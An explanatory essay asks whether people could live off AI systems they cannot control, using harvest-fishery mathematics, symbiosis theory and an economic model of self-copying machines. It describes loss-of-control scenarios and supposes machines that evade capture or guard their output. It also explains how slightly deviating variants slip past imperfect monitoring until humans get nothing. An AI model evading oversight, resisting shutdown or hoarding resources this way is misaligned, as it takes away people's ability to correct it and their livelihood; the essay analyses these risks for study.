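# Could humans live indefinitely off AI systems they do not control?

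## What living off uncontrolled AI systems would mean

Fishers live off wild fish that they neither breed nor direct. It is an open question in AI safety whether people could live off artificial intelligence in the same way after losing the power to direct or stop it. In March 1995, the biologist Thomas Ray set out an early plan for something similar in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*. He wanted the owners of thousands of computers on the internet to donate spare processing time to a population of small, self-copying programs. The programs would mutate, compete and evolve without human direction, and people would search the results for anything useful.

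The programs would run on Tierra, Ray's software for simulating a computer that nobody had built in hardware. Each machine would run Tierra as a low-priority background task, so the programs would get only the processor time that the owner was not using. Processor time was the programs' equivalent of food. More of it would be available at night, and Ray imagined programs migrating around the planet every day to stay on the dark side. On a single computer, evolution in Tierra had tended to stall, because a program of twenty to sixty bytes that only copied itself quickly could outcompete anything more elaborate. Cleverer behaviour might be an advantage on a network where conditions varied between machines and changed over time.

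"Digital naturalists" would observe the reserve, capture promising programs and breed them on farms, sometimes splicing in handwritten code. Ray wanted to leave the wild evolution alone because people cannot breed for what they cannot imagine. Someone who knew only algae would never set out to breed corn, and would not know how to do it even with a full description of corn. Ray ruled out accounting software as a product, but the farmed programs would suit jobs where users can judge performance without reading the code, as an owner can tell whether a puppy has learned to bark at strangers.

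The proposal for wild software would leave people with a great deal of control. Breeders would neuter the programs before selling them and run them where mutation could not occur, so the programs would not evolve on customers' machines. The reserve itself would also be contained. Tierra's programs could run only on a simulated computer, so a real computer would treat them as data, and the software that carried messages between machines did not evolve. Any machine's owner could shut Tierra down there at any time, which would be a "local catastrophe" for the programs.

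The plan would be very different without those safeguards. If the copies sold to customers were not sterile, they could spread and evolve by themselves. Without containment, the programs would compete for the whole machine instead of using only its idle time, and without an off switch, owners could no longer choose whether to donate processor time. People could still look over what the programs made and take some of it, as fishers do. People would also control the computers and electricity that the programs needed, for as long as they were the ones supplying them.

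An uncontrolled AI system is one that keeps running, acquiring resources or copying itself while nobody is able to redirect or stop it. This is close to two official definitions of "loss of control" that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets side by side. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report refers to systems outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The review of definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found little agreement beyond that. Apollo Research, for example, grades loss of control largely by the damage done, on a scale that *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes as running from minor "deviation" to a "strict" loss that is maximally severe and permanent.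 The definition used here leaves out damage because defining loss of control as catastrophe would rule out the question of whether people might live with it.

An AI system can be uncontrolled without having escaped. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive route, in which people hand over important decisions under competitive pressure or because they trust the systems' judgement. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also includes the case in which people may come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot collectively decide to shut it off. Ray's reserve suggests how this could happen even if every off switch worked, since each owner can clear only one machine, not the whole population. People can also lose only part of their control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and achieving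 goals. On that account, a fisher has lost only some of it, because she sets herself the goal of a catch and usually gets one, though she has no say in what the fish do.

### Four ways of making a living

Capture means taking what the systems produce. Ray's harvest is the typical example, and it does not require taming anything. As Ray pointed out, alligators do not become domesticated, yet people ranch them for their hides. A firm would be living by capture if it copied chip designs that AI systems had made for their own use.

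Exchange means being paid for something the systems need. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote that machines would need people to help produce new machines, fuel them, repair them and recycle old ones into new ones. A present-day equivalent would be a technician whom AI systems pay to replace failed chips.

A claim is income from ownership, tax or law, such as the rent a landowner collects from a data centre that nobody can switch off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live on retirement income of this kind under a law that all parties accept. Leavings are whatever the systems discard or ignore. A town that heated its houses with waste heat from the same data centre would be living on leavings. The roles were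 reversed in Ray's reserve, where programs lived on the processor time that people left idle.

These ways of living would fail for different reasons. Capture fails if people take faster than the stock renews, or if the systems start guarding what they make. Exchange fails once the systems no longer need what people sell. A claim is worth only what courts, police or some other force can make the systems hand over. Living off leavings fails if the systems find a use for them or leave less behind, as when a more efficient data centre wastes less heat.

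Exchange is the oldest ground for optimism. Butler expected people to become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and thought people would probably be better off for it. Machines would treat them kindly because they could not continue without human help. Butler expected this to hold only until machines had reproductive organs of their own. Machinery was already helping to make machinery in 1863, and Butler wrote that people wanted nothing more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Butler's letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea, counts at least three authors who wrote at length about self-reproducing, evolving machines in the twenty years or so after 1860.

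In *Artificial Life* (1990), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin described how artificial organisms might stop depending on people. One of their examples was the computer virus, then fairly new. In the fall of 1988 a virus had brought computing at many American universities and national laboratories to a standstill. Such a virus could copy itself, but it needed a programmer to invent and improve it. Farmer and Belin regarded this as a kind of symbiosis. They expected it to continue for a while in a commercial form, with people editing the "genomes" of artificial organisms to the benefit of both, until the organisms took over the editing. They thought artificial life would fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century if a few conceptual breakthroughs came. They found its military uses particularly frightening, because people might be unable to dismantle self-reproducing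 war machines even after everyone had agreed to do so.

Butler's worry was about reproduction and theirs was about redesign, but both concern what Mohseni treats as a single quantity, the AI's independence. He defines it as the share of an AI population's output that it could still produce without human contribution. Ray's programs had zero independence because they could not exist without donated computers. At full independence, exchange ends because people have nothing left to sell. Capture and leavings could continue in principle, since neither relied on people being needed.

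### Better off than what?

Living off something can help it, harm it or leave it unaffected. Biologists classify close relationships between species by their effect on each partner's fitness, which is roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. In mutualism both partners gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains and the other is harmed.

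The categories differ by degree. In *From friend to foe and back*, Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025) place them on a single scale. They model a host and its partner, such as a bean plant and the soil bacteria that supply it with nitrogen. The net effect on the host is the benefit it receives minus what it loses by giving. In their standard case, the host gives services worth 5 to the partner and loses 0.6 per unit, or 3 in total. A partner that returns 4 is a mutualist, one that returns 3 is a commensal, and one that returns 2 is an antagonist, even though it still provides something of value.

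The relationship between people and AI has to be judged the same way, by counting all its benefits and harms. A town might be kept very comfortable by waste heat from AI systems that had also taken over its farmland. It would benefit from the heating but could still be much worse off overall.

Gains and losses have to be measured against a baseline. Biologists typically compare hosts with and without their microbial partner, but *The symbiont side of symbiosis* notes that they rarely compare the microbe with and without its host. A party's no-interaction baseline is how well off it would be if the other did not exist. For people, Mohseni takes this to be their situation before AI. AI systems would not exist without people, so for them Mohseni uses what they could achieve with all the resources and no human contribution. The relationship is a mutualism only if both sides end up above their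 baselines.

Adaptation complicates this comparison. De Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann showed in *Understanding mutualism when there is adaptation to the partner* (2005) that the measured benefit of a partnership depends on whether one counts the partners' adaptations to each other. Suppose people lived off AI for a century and forgot how to farm without it. Switching it off would be ruinous, so a test that compared life with AI to life just after its removal would show a large benefit, even if people were poorer than their great-grandparents. It would be fairer to compare their lives with life before AI.

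A party's disagreement point is what it has left if bargaining fails. This can be worse than the baseline, because the other party now exists and may take land, energy and materials. Suppose people had 100 before AI and would have 50 if talks broke down. An offer of 60 is then worth accepting. Both sides prefer peace on those terms to a fight, but people are 40 percent poorer than if AI had never existed. Mohseni's case against relying on mutual need centers on this gap.

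So surviving and being better off are separate tests. If people need 30 to stay alive, a deal that gives them 60 lets them survive without making them better off. Continued help from AI can also fail the survival test. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turned Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model and found that natural selection among AI systems can preserve some helpfulness, but too little for humans to survive.

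### Three meanings of "stable"

Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts from ecology and judged the general term "so ambiguous as to be useless". They recommended naming the specific property one means. Three properties matter for people living off AI.

The simplest is that the numbers settle, so that the human and AI populations stay roughly where they are. A more demanding property is recovery, meaning that the numbers return to their old level after a shock. A state that does this after any small disturbance is a stable equilibrium. Settling does not guarantee recovery. Imagine two populations of machines that both balance at 1,000, and a fault that destroys ten machines in each. In one population the gap from 1,000 halves every year, and in the other it doubles:

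- Stable: 990, 995, 997.5, 998.75 …
- Unstable: 990, 980, 960, 920 …

The unstable population is gone in the seventh year. If it had started with ten machines too many, it would have kept growing, which might be no better for people who share land and electricity with it. Without a fault, both populations would have stayed at 1,000 indefinitely, and nobody could have told them apart by counting the machines.

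Evolutionary stability, by contrast, means that no rare variant can invade the population. Suppose every machine leaves a tenth of its electricity to people, except for one in a thousand that leaves none and uses the extra electricity to copy itself. If its line grows 10 percent a year relative to the rest, it will make up half the population in a little over seventy years. The total number of machines could stay steady throughout, and recover from every power cut, while the people's share of the electricity fell toward zero. Mohseni applies this test to alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts for human benefit. A population of aligned systems is evolutionarily stable if less aligned variants cannot invade while they are rare.

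A partnership can also have more than one stable state. In a model by Jäger and colleagues, two species can settle into either mutualism or antagonism, depending on where they start. As the burden of helping slowly rises, mutualism persists up to a threshold and then gives way to antagonism. Lowering the burden again does not bring mutualism back. If human dealings with AI worked this way, decades of good results would be poor evidence that the arrangement was safe, and clear signs of trouble could come too late.

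### Why the evidence is indirect

No society has lived off AI systems that were beyond all human control, so there are no outcomes to study. Researchers also can't run a controlled experiment, as a biologist can by raising one set of hosts with a microbe and another without it, because there is only one human population.

The remaining evidence comes from models and analogies, and analogies are easy to overextend. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often reached outcomes short of catastrophe. It argues that there is no reason to expect different odds for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The historical claim is reasonable, although relationships that ended in extinction leave fewer cases to study. Applying the same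 odds to AI is much harder to justify, because the species in the sample do not redesign themselves from one generation to the next and cannot copy an adult in minutes.

Five kinds of evidence bear on the question, each with a different weakness. Mathematical models of harvesting, markets, bargaining and evolution give exact answers, but these depend on the models' assumptions. Experiments on evolving populations, including heavily harvested fish, test some of those assumptions on living things, though only over the few generations that fit in a laboratory study. Comparative and field evidence on species that live off one another covers millions of years, but those species are very unlike software. History includes people who lived for generations on income from production that others ran, but those others were also human. AI systems now in use are the right kind of partner to study, but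 people can still switch most of them off.

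## Harvest models: taking from a stock that renews itself

The mathematics of living off a population that nobody directs comes mostly from the economics of fishing. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the summer of 1951, when the Canadian economist Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. Catches had not risen for years, although there were many more traps and fishermen, and the fishermen earned little. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon blamed the fishery's lack of an owner. Anyone could fish, so people kept joining until no one made a profit.

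The Gordon–Schaefer model later combined this argument with a biologist's equation for population growth. It is the usual starting point for the economics of harvesting, and it describes capture in its simplest form, in which people take from a population and it grows back.

### Growth, catch and yield

The model starts from a stock of N fish, or machines, which grows each year by

rN(1 − N/K).

In the logistic model of population growth, K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that its surroundings can support, and r is the yearly growth rate while the population is small and uncrowded. Suppose r is 0.5 and K is 1,000. A stock of 100 adds 45 in a year because it has few parents, and a stock of 900 also adds 45 because it has little room. Growth is greatest halfway, at 500, where it reaches 125 a year. Some real populations fit this model reasonably well. Radovich and MacCall fitted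 it to surveys of northern anchovy eggs and larvae from 1951 to 1975, and estimated an r of 0.36 and a carrying capacity of 4 million short tons, with the fastest growth at 2 million.

Each year harvesters take

qEN,

where E is their effort, such as days at sea, and q is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. With q at 0.01, twenty units of effort take a fifth of the stock, whatever its size.

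The stock holds steady when the catch equals the growth. Setting the two expressions equal gives N = K(1 − qE/r), so in this example every extra unit of effort lowers the stock by 20. Multiplying that stock by qE gives the sustainable yield, qEK(1 − qE/r). As effort increases, this yield rises and then falls, peaking at the maximum sustainable yield, rK/4, when the stock is half the carrying capacity. In this example, the peak is a catch of 125 from a stock of 500, with 25 units of effort, and the stock falls to zero at 50 units.

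Gordon used a simpler relation, in which the stock fell in a straight line as the catch rose. More effort always brought in more fish, though fewer for each extra unit. Parent and colleagues show that the biologist Milner Schaefer put the growth curve into Gordon's model in 1957, three years after Gordon's paper. This replaced Gordon's ever-rising line with the dome. The difference matters to anyone who responds to a falling income by working harder, because extra work past the top of the dome lowers the lasting catch.

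Money comes in through a price p for each fish and a cost c for each unit of effort, so that profit is pqEN − cE. With a price of 1 and a cost of 2, three outcomes stand out:

| | Effort | Stock | Yearly catch | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest profit | 20 | 600 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Largest catch | 25 | 500 | 125 | 50 | 75 |
| Open access | 40 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

A single owner who cared only about yearly profit would leave more fish in the sea than one who wanted the largest catch. Going from 20 to 25 units of effort adds 5 to the catch but 10 to the cost.

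### When anyone may harvest

At a stock of 600, a unit of effort brings in 6 and costs 2. A newcomer sees a profit of 4 and buys a boat. Part of the newcomer's catch would otherwise have gone to the other boats, now or later, but the newcomer does not pay for their loss. Others do the same, and the fleet grows until a unit of effort earns only what it costs. This happens when pqN = c, which gives a stock of c/(pq), or 200. The fleet is then twice as large as the most profitable fleet and catches a third less.

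Gordon's summary was that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent is what the harvest earns beyond the cost of the boats and people who bring it in. Under open access, fishers still earn a living, but they do no better than they would in another job. If people harvested uncontrolled AI systems under open access, they could end up no better off than if they had not harvested them, even if the systems were enormously productive.

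The catch also depends on what people could earn elsewhere. *Bioeconomic Models*, a textbook chapter from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), includes in the cost of fishing what people could have earned in their next best occupation. Suppose AI systems have taken over most other work, so that people give up less by fishing and the cost of a unit of effort falls from 2 to 1. The open-access stock then drops from 200 to 100, and people put in 45 units of effort instead of 40 but catch 45 instead of 80.

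Open access takes time to run a stock down. *Algunos aspectos de la dinamica de las poblaciones* (Schaefer 1955), the Spanish edition of a 1954 paper, models a fishery where effort grows while the stock is above the break-even level and shrinks while it is below. Schaefer proved that such a fishery, if unregulated, has a stable equilibrium at the break-even stock. If the fleet reacts quickly compared with the fish, too many boats join, the stock falls below break-even, some boats leave, and the cycle repeats with smaller swings. The stock declines smoothly when the fleet reacts slowly. With break-even at 30 percent of the unfished stock, the decline is smooth if the growth constant of the fish is at least about nine times that of the fleet.

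Schaefer worked through two cases, one in which the fishery settled smoothly and one in which it oscillated first. In both, the early catch rose above the maximum sustainable yield before falling to its long-term level. Those early catches came partly from running down the stock. Such catches can continue for a long time. In an FAO example, boats enter and leave the fishery for fifty years before it settles.

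Gordon's remedy, as FAO quotes it in a history of fishing rights, was to make the fishery private or government property under unified direction. An owner only needs to keep other people's boats out, not control the fish. This is the most encouraging part of the model for people who have lost control of AI, because they could take the full 80 from the stock every year without directing any machines, as long as they could still regulate one another's harvesting.

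### Fixed needs and tipping points

Harvesters who put in the same effort every year take less when the stock is low, which helps it recover. People who depend on a harvest need about the same amount of food and electricity every year, so they may take the same amount even when the stock is low, as they would under a fixed quota.

Suppose people need 120 machines a year. The stock can supply this steadily when its yearly growth, 0.5N(1 − N/1000), equals 120, which happens when N is 600 or 400. The level of 600 is stable, because a few extra machines slow the growth and a few missing ones speed it up, so the number returns to 600. The level of 400 is unstable. Slightly above it, the stock grows by more than 120 a year and climbs to 600, but slightly below it, the stock grows by less than 120 and people eventually use it up.

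The stock falls slowly at first. From 390, it shrinks by about one in the first year, then to 372 after ten years and 310 after twenty. It runs out in the twenty-ninth year. Until then people get their full 120 every year, so the decline shows in their workload but not in their income. They need about 31 units of effort at the start, 39 after twenty years, and almost 100 in the last year they meet the quota. A fleet working for profit would have quit when the stock fell below 200, but people who needed the harvest to stay alive would carry on.

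A larger quota leaves a smaller margin. At a quota of 125, the maximum sustainable yield, the two solutions merge at a stock of 500, and a stock that falls below that keeps shrinking until it collapses. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online lecture that uses the same values of r, K and q, adds random good and bad years to the model and compares two policies that would bring in the same catch if every year were average. With a fixed quota of 125, 68.5 percent of 2,000 simulated fisheries collapsed within a century. None collapsed when effort was held constant, so that the catch rose and fell with the stock. Real fisheries have also collapsed under catch limits that left too little margin.

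Staying below the maximum is harder when nobody knows what it is. Schaefer estimated it for Pacific halibut from catch records that began in 1915, after years of fishing. The records alone gave a maximum of 28.25 million pounds a year. When he assumed instead that a few older reports described an almost untouched population, he got 36.9 million, 31 percent more. If the lower figure were right, a fixed quota at the higher one would eventually wipe out the stock. Schaefer recommended collecting good statistics early in a fishery's life, because the industry would resist cutting its catches later to let researchers observe a larger stock. People who began counting machines only after coming to depend on them would have the same difficulty estimating the maximum.

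Another assumption behind the growth curve is that a small population recovers if people leave it alone. Some populations do not, for instance because scattered animals fail to find mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, and in its strong form growth turns negative below some threshold. Suppose the threshold in the example is 250. Harvesting is profitable until the stock is down to 200, so an open-access fleet takes it below 250, and the population then dies out even if all fishing stops. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn 1982) gives the general rule that extinction follows if the minimum viable population is larger than the smallest stock worth harvesting, however expensive the last few animals would be to catch.

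Software alone may have almost no minimum population below which it can't recover, since a single surviving copy can be copied again. Hardware could have a high minimum, because a factory that makes advanced chips needs many customers to cover its costs. A machine population too small to support the factory would shrink as its parts wore out.

### When an owner profits from extinction

Ownership removes the race between boats, but it does not guarantee that the stock survives. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a sole owner may make the most money by taking everything. For this to happen, as Sinn reports it, the price must exceed the cost of each catch even as the stock dwindles to zero. The owner's discount rate, which is the yearly return the owner could earn by investing elsewhere, must also be high enough compared with the growth rate of the stock.

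A fish left in the sea is also an investment, and its offspring are the return. In a nearly empty sea that return is r, or 50 percent a year in the example. An owner who can get 60 percent elsewhere makes more by selling every fish and investing the money. If each fish costs the same to catch however few remain, the best stock to keep is (K/2)(1 − d/r), where d is the discount rate. The owner keeps 400 fish at a discount rate of 10 percent and none at 50 percent or more.

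The threshold is higher if fish cost more to catch as they get scarcer, because leaving some in the sea then also keeps costs down. But a discount rate above 2r is always enough for extinction to pay, as long as the cost of catching a fish stays below its price and falls ever more slowly as the stock grows.

The Gordon–Schaefer model fails the first condition. Catching one fish costs c/(qN), or 200/N in the example, so the last fish would cost 200 to catch and sell for 1. An impatient owner therefore runs the stock down but stops well short of zero. The best stock is 600 at a discount rate of zero, about 537 at 10 percent and about 370 at 50 percent. As the rate rises without limit, the stock approaches 200, the open-access level. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, a review of Clark's work, treats open access and the greatest sustained profit as the two ends of one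 model, where the discount rate is infinite and zero respectively.

A stock that is already small is in more danger. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, analysed a sole owner whose benefits are not proportional to the harvest. If the population needs some minimum size to survive, extinction is the most profitable outcome when the starting stock is low enough, whatever the discount rate. Without such a minimum, extinction is most profitable only if the discount rate also exceeds the species' growth potential.

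AI systems might meet Clark's condition on cost. Sinn notes that Peruvian anchovy swim in shoals, so a boat's catch may stay high until the last fish is caught. Machines gathered in a few large data centres could be equally easy to find. AI systems would be much less likely to meet the condition on growth, because a population that doubles every year has an r of about 0.69, and few owners have another investment that returns 69 percent a year. Smith (1975) argued in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture* that mammoths and other large herd animals were vulnerable because they were easy to hunt, valuable to kill and slow to breed. Machines might also be easy to take and valuable, but they would not be slow to multiply.

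### Machines in place of fish

The model applies when taking reduces the population or slows its growth, as it would if people took the machines themselves, or the electricity and processor time that the machines used to make more machines. It does not apply to some kinds of capture, such as copying a chip design, which a firm can do any number of times without depleting the stock.

Fast growth protects a stock well against harvesting of that sort. If r rises from 0.5 to 5, with growth counted continuously instead of in yearly steps and everything else unchanged, the forty units of effort that held the slow stock at 200 leave the fast one at 920 and bring in 368 a year instead of 80. A fixed need of 120 becomes dangerous only if the stock falls below about 25, compared with 400 before.

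The break-even stock is still 200, since c/(pq) does not depend on the growth rate r, and open access could in principle push the fast stock down that far. That would take 400 units of effort, ten times as much as before. People are limited in number and machines copy themselves quickly, so there may never be enough harvesters. Overharvesting, the central worry in fisheries, may therefore be a minor one for people living off AI.

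Catchability is a more serious problem. FAO lists constant fishing technology among the model's assumptions, and adds that catchability often changes as technology improves. In fishing, the harvesters have made the improvements. According to MacCall, the average effective capacity of a boat in the California sardine fleet grew from about 60 tons in the early 1930s to 120 tons in 1946. Harvested fish also evolve, but only over generations, whereas AI systems could respond within days by encrypting what they make, moving it or guarding it.

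Suppose they do, and each unit of effort takes a smaller share of the stock. With the original growth rate, price and cost, the effect on people is as follows:

| Catchability | Break-even stock | Most profitable stock | Greatest profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 200 | 600 | 80 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 700 | 45 |
| 0.0025 | 800 | 900 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 1,000 (no harvest) | 0 |

As catchability falls, profit falls faster than the stock rises. Halving catchability cuts people's highest possible income by 44 percent. At a catchability of 0.002, effort covers its cost only when the stock is full, at 1,000. Any catch takes the stock below that level, so harvesting is no longer profitable. Faster growth does not help, because the break-even stock is 1,000 for any growth rate r.

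A fishery biologist would call that last population healthy, but the people who used to live off it have nothing. Fisheries managers track the size of the stock because a fisher's living usually depends on it. If the stock were machines that evade capture, we could learn almost nothing about how people were doing by counting them.

### Sharing the land

The standard harvest model leaves out competition for resources between the stock and the people who live off it. A large stock of cod takes up none of the fishers' farmland, but machines need land and electricity that people also use. An invented example shows how much difference this competition could make.

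Suppose people could produce 150 a year by themselves if there were no machines, and every machine takes a thousandth of the land and energy they need to do it. Their own production is then 150(1 − N/1000). They can also harvest the machines, with the original growth rate, catchability, price and cost:

| | Stock | Own production | Harvest profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
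| Open access | 200 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Best total | 450 | 82.5 | 68.75 | 151.25 |
| Greatest harvest profit | 600 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Capture fails | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People would have 150 if they never interacted with the machines, and even the best possible management raises that by less than one percent. People come out ahead only if they keep the stock between 400 and 500. A manager who maximized profit from the harvest, as in a fishery textbook, would leave people with 140, less than they would have had without the machines.

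Under open access, people have 120. Removing the last 200 machines would return 30 a year to them in land and energy, which would benefit everyone. No single harvester would do it, because below a stock of 200 each catch costs more than it earns, and most of the freed land would go to other people. Harvesting can therefore leave people worse off than before without removing the machines that caused the loss.

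The possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. If people get everything right, they end up with 1.25 more than their baseline, but they lose all 150 if they can no longer capture anything. If catchability halves, the best total they can reach is 101.25, at a stock of 550. These results depend on the numbers chosen, and the possible gain could be large with more productive machines.

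### A passive stock

Schaefer noted that his equation for a fleet's growth is the same as one earlier researchers had used for predators. In every version of the model, people are the predators. In the land example, machines can crowd people only by being numerous. The equations include no way for machines to drive harvesters off, take land on purpose or offer people something to leave them alone. Catchability can fall only if the person using the model changes it by hand, so the model cannot predict whether machines would learn to evade capture or how quickly.

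The model also simplifies the people. When fishing becomes unprofitable, boats leave, and the model leaves out what happens to their crews. That is reasonable for a single fishery on a coast with other work. But if a whole society lives off AI, there may be no other work, and people who stop living off it could starve.

Within those limits, the models support part of the fishing analogy. People can harvest a stock indefinitely without controlling it, as long as they limit how much they take and leave a margin for bad years. The stock must also stay catchable and be unable to fight back. Fish are weak enough that fishers can assume this, but AI systems that had escaped human control might not be.

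## A market model of machines that copy themselves

The harvest models assume that every fish is equally easy to catch. In real stocks, some fish are harder to catch than others, and if those fish leave more offspring, the stock changes while people live off it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes (2024), studies a market version of this problem. It describes an economy where machines turn electricity into goods for people and copies of themselves, and where machines can differ in how much they devote to copying.

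People in this economy own all the electricity and all the firms, and they can unplug any machine. But they can't rewrite the software that divides each machine's output between goods and copies of itself. If people can lose their livelihoods even with these advantages, owning the machines and being able to unplug them offers less protection than it seems.

Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) raised this worry before Ely and Szentes' model, imagining a steel company and a mining-robot company that sell only to each other and keep growing whether or not anybody else wants steel. The essay also offered some reassurance, reasoning that the earliest companies had to sell to people and later ones sold to those companies, so everything should ultimately serve people unless a closed loop forms by accident. Ely and Szentes' model is about what happens after a small accident of that kind.

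### The best harvest

Machines in the model last for one cycle of production, so each generation has to replace itself before anything is left for people. If there are H machines and one unit of electricity, and they produce F(H, 1) in total, people can consume

F(H, 1) − H.

The efficient number of machines makes this as large as possible. At that number, one more machine would add one unit of output, just enough to replace it.

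Suppose total output is 4H/(1 + H):

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, so one machine could stand for a million. More machines always produce more, but because they share a fixed supply of electricity, the extra output beyond H = 1 does not cover the extra replacements. At H = 3 the machines produce only enough to replace themselves.

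The last column is a yield curve like the one for fish, with three machines as the carrying capacity and efficient consumption as the maximum sustainable yield. Fishery biologists use the same formula, which they call the Beverton–Holt curve. Here it peaks at a third of the carrying capacity, whereas the logistic curve peaks at half.

Unlike in a fishery, where fishers decide how much to catch, the software here sets the harvest. Each machine makes h copies of itself before it starts producing goods, and every copy inherits the same h. In the efficient economy, h is 1, and each machine gets one unit of electricity and makes one copy and one unit of goods. The price of electricity is also 1, so people earn 1 by selling it and spend that on the goods.

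### What buyers can see

Suppose a coding error produces a few machines with an h of 1.1. On average, each makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of goods per cycle. The outcome depends on what buyers know.

If buyers can read h exactly, they can pay different prices for different machines. If they pay nothing for the variant's copies, a firm running a variant earns 0.9 from goods and pays 1 for electricity, so it loses money even if the machine was free. The firm leaves the machine unplugged, and the variant dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome can be stable in this case. But transparency alone does not guarantee it. If the variant's copies sold for 1, like everyone else's, the firm would earn 2 from either kind of machine and have no reason to unplug the variant.

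If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, variants get the same price and the same electricity. Their numbers grow by 10 percent a cycle while the originals only replace themselves. The table follows the example from a start of one variant per million machines, assuming that people keep every machine running and divide the electricity equally:

| Cycle | Original machines | Variants | Left for people |
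|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 130 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 140 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 145 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 150 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.11 |
| 160 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

People lose 5 percent of their consumption in the first 130 cycles and nearly all the rest in the next 20. The cause is a variant that keeps back only a tenth more than it should and multiplies until there is no electricity to spare. The original machines are still there at the end, unchanged, but each now gets only enough electricity to make one copy.

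Ely and Szentes do not model this path. They ask whether the variants grow while they are rare and prices are held fixed, and separately work out which market equilibria exist. When machines are opaque, there are two equilibria. One is the efficient economy, which any variant with h above 1 can invade. In the other, machines make only machines and the price of electricity is zero. People still own everything, but their property is worthless and they consume nothing.

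The zero-consumption economy is stable, so chance variation alone would not restart the production of goods. Each machine there can produce only one unit in total, so a variant that made 0.9 copies of itself and 0.1 units of goods would decline in number by 10 percent each cycle.

### Why small deviations escape

In the realistic, intermediate case, buyers cannot predict what a machine will do, even if they have its code, but they can measure what it has done. In the model, they see a reading of how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most a. An original machine always gives a reading between 1 − a and 1 + a, so any higher reading must come from a variant.

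Ely and Szentes prove that if the readings contain any error, however small, the only stable equilibrium is the one where people consume nothing.

Their proof gives the market as much power as possible, by assuming that a variant's copies are all lost whenever its reading is too high. The variant then multiplies each cycle by at least

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The first factor is the number of copies and the second is the chance of getting away with it. The variant invades if the product is above 1.

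Suppose the error can be up to 0.1 in either direction, and that large errors are rarer than small ones, with their frequency falling in a straight line to zero at the limit. If buyers destroy every batch of copies with a reading above 1.1, variants do as follows:

| Copies per cycle | Chance of detection | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
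| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

The variant with 1.1 copies, which ruined the opaque economy, now dies out quickly, but the one with 1.01 copies survives. Its advantage is a tenth as large, but its chance of detection is a hundredth as large, because it is detected only when the error is very close to its upper limit. At any level of precision, shrinking the deviation reduces the penalty faster than the advantage, so a small enough deviation always has a net advantage.

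This depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as its size approaches the limit, which is plausible for most measurements. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, the variant with 1.01 copies would be caught 5 percent of the time. Its growth factor would then be 0.96, and it would die out along with every other variant.

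The result also depends on what buyers believe. In the efficient equilibrium, they are certain that every machine is an original until a reading proves otherwise, so a reading of 1.099 does not lower the price the seller gets. A buyer who suspected that a few variants existed would pay less for a machine with that reading.

### How fast the slide would be

The theorem gives no timescale. Evolutionary stability depends only on whether a variant grows, so one that grows by one part in a million per cycle counts as an invader just as one that doubles does.

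In the example with errors up to 0.1, the most successful variant makes about 1.01 copies and gains about half a percent per cycle. Starting from one in a million, it would need about 2,800 cycles to make up half of all machines. If the errors were a tenth as large, the best variant would gain only 0.005 percent per cycle, and the same spread would take about 276,000 cycles, roughly a hundred times as long.

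So better monitoring is very useful in practice, even though it doesn't change the final outcome in the model. How long it delays that outcome depends on the length of a cycle. If machines took a year to replace themselves, 2,800 cycles would be longer than most civilizations have lasted. For software that produced a new generation every day, it would be less than eight years. Variants could also start from more than one in a million or arise repeatedly, and either would shorten the delay.

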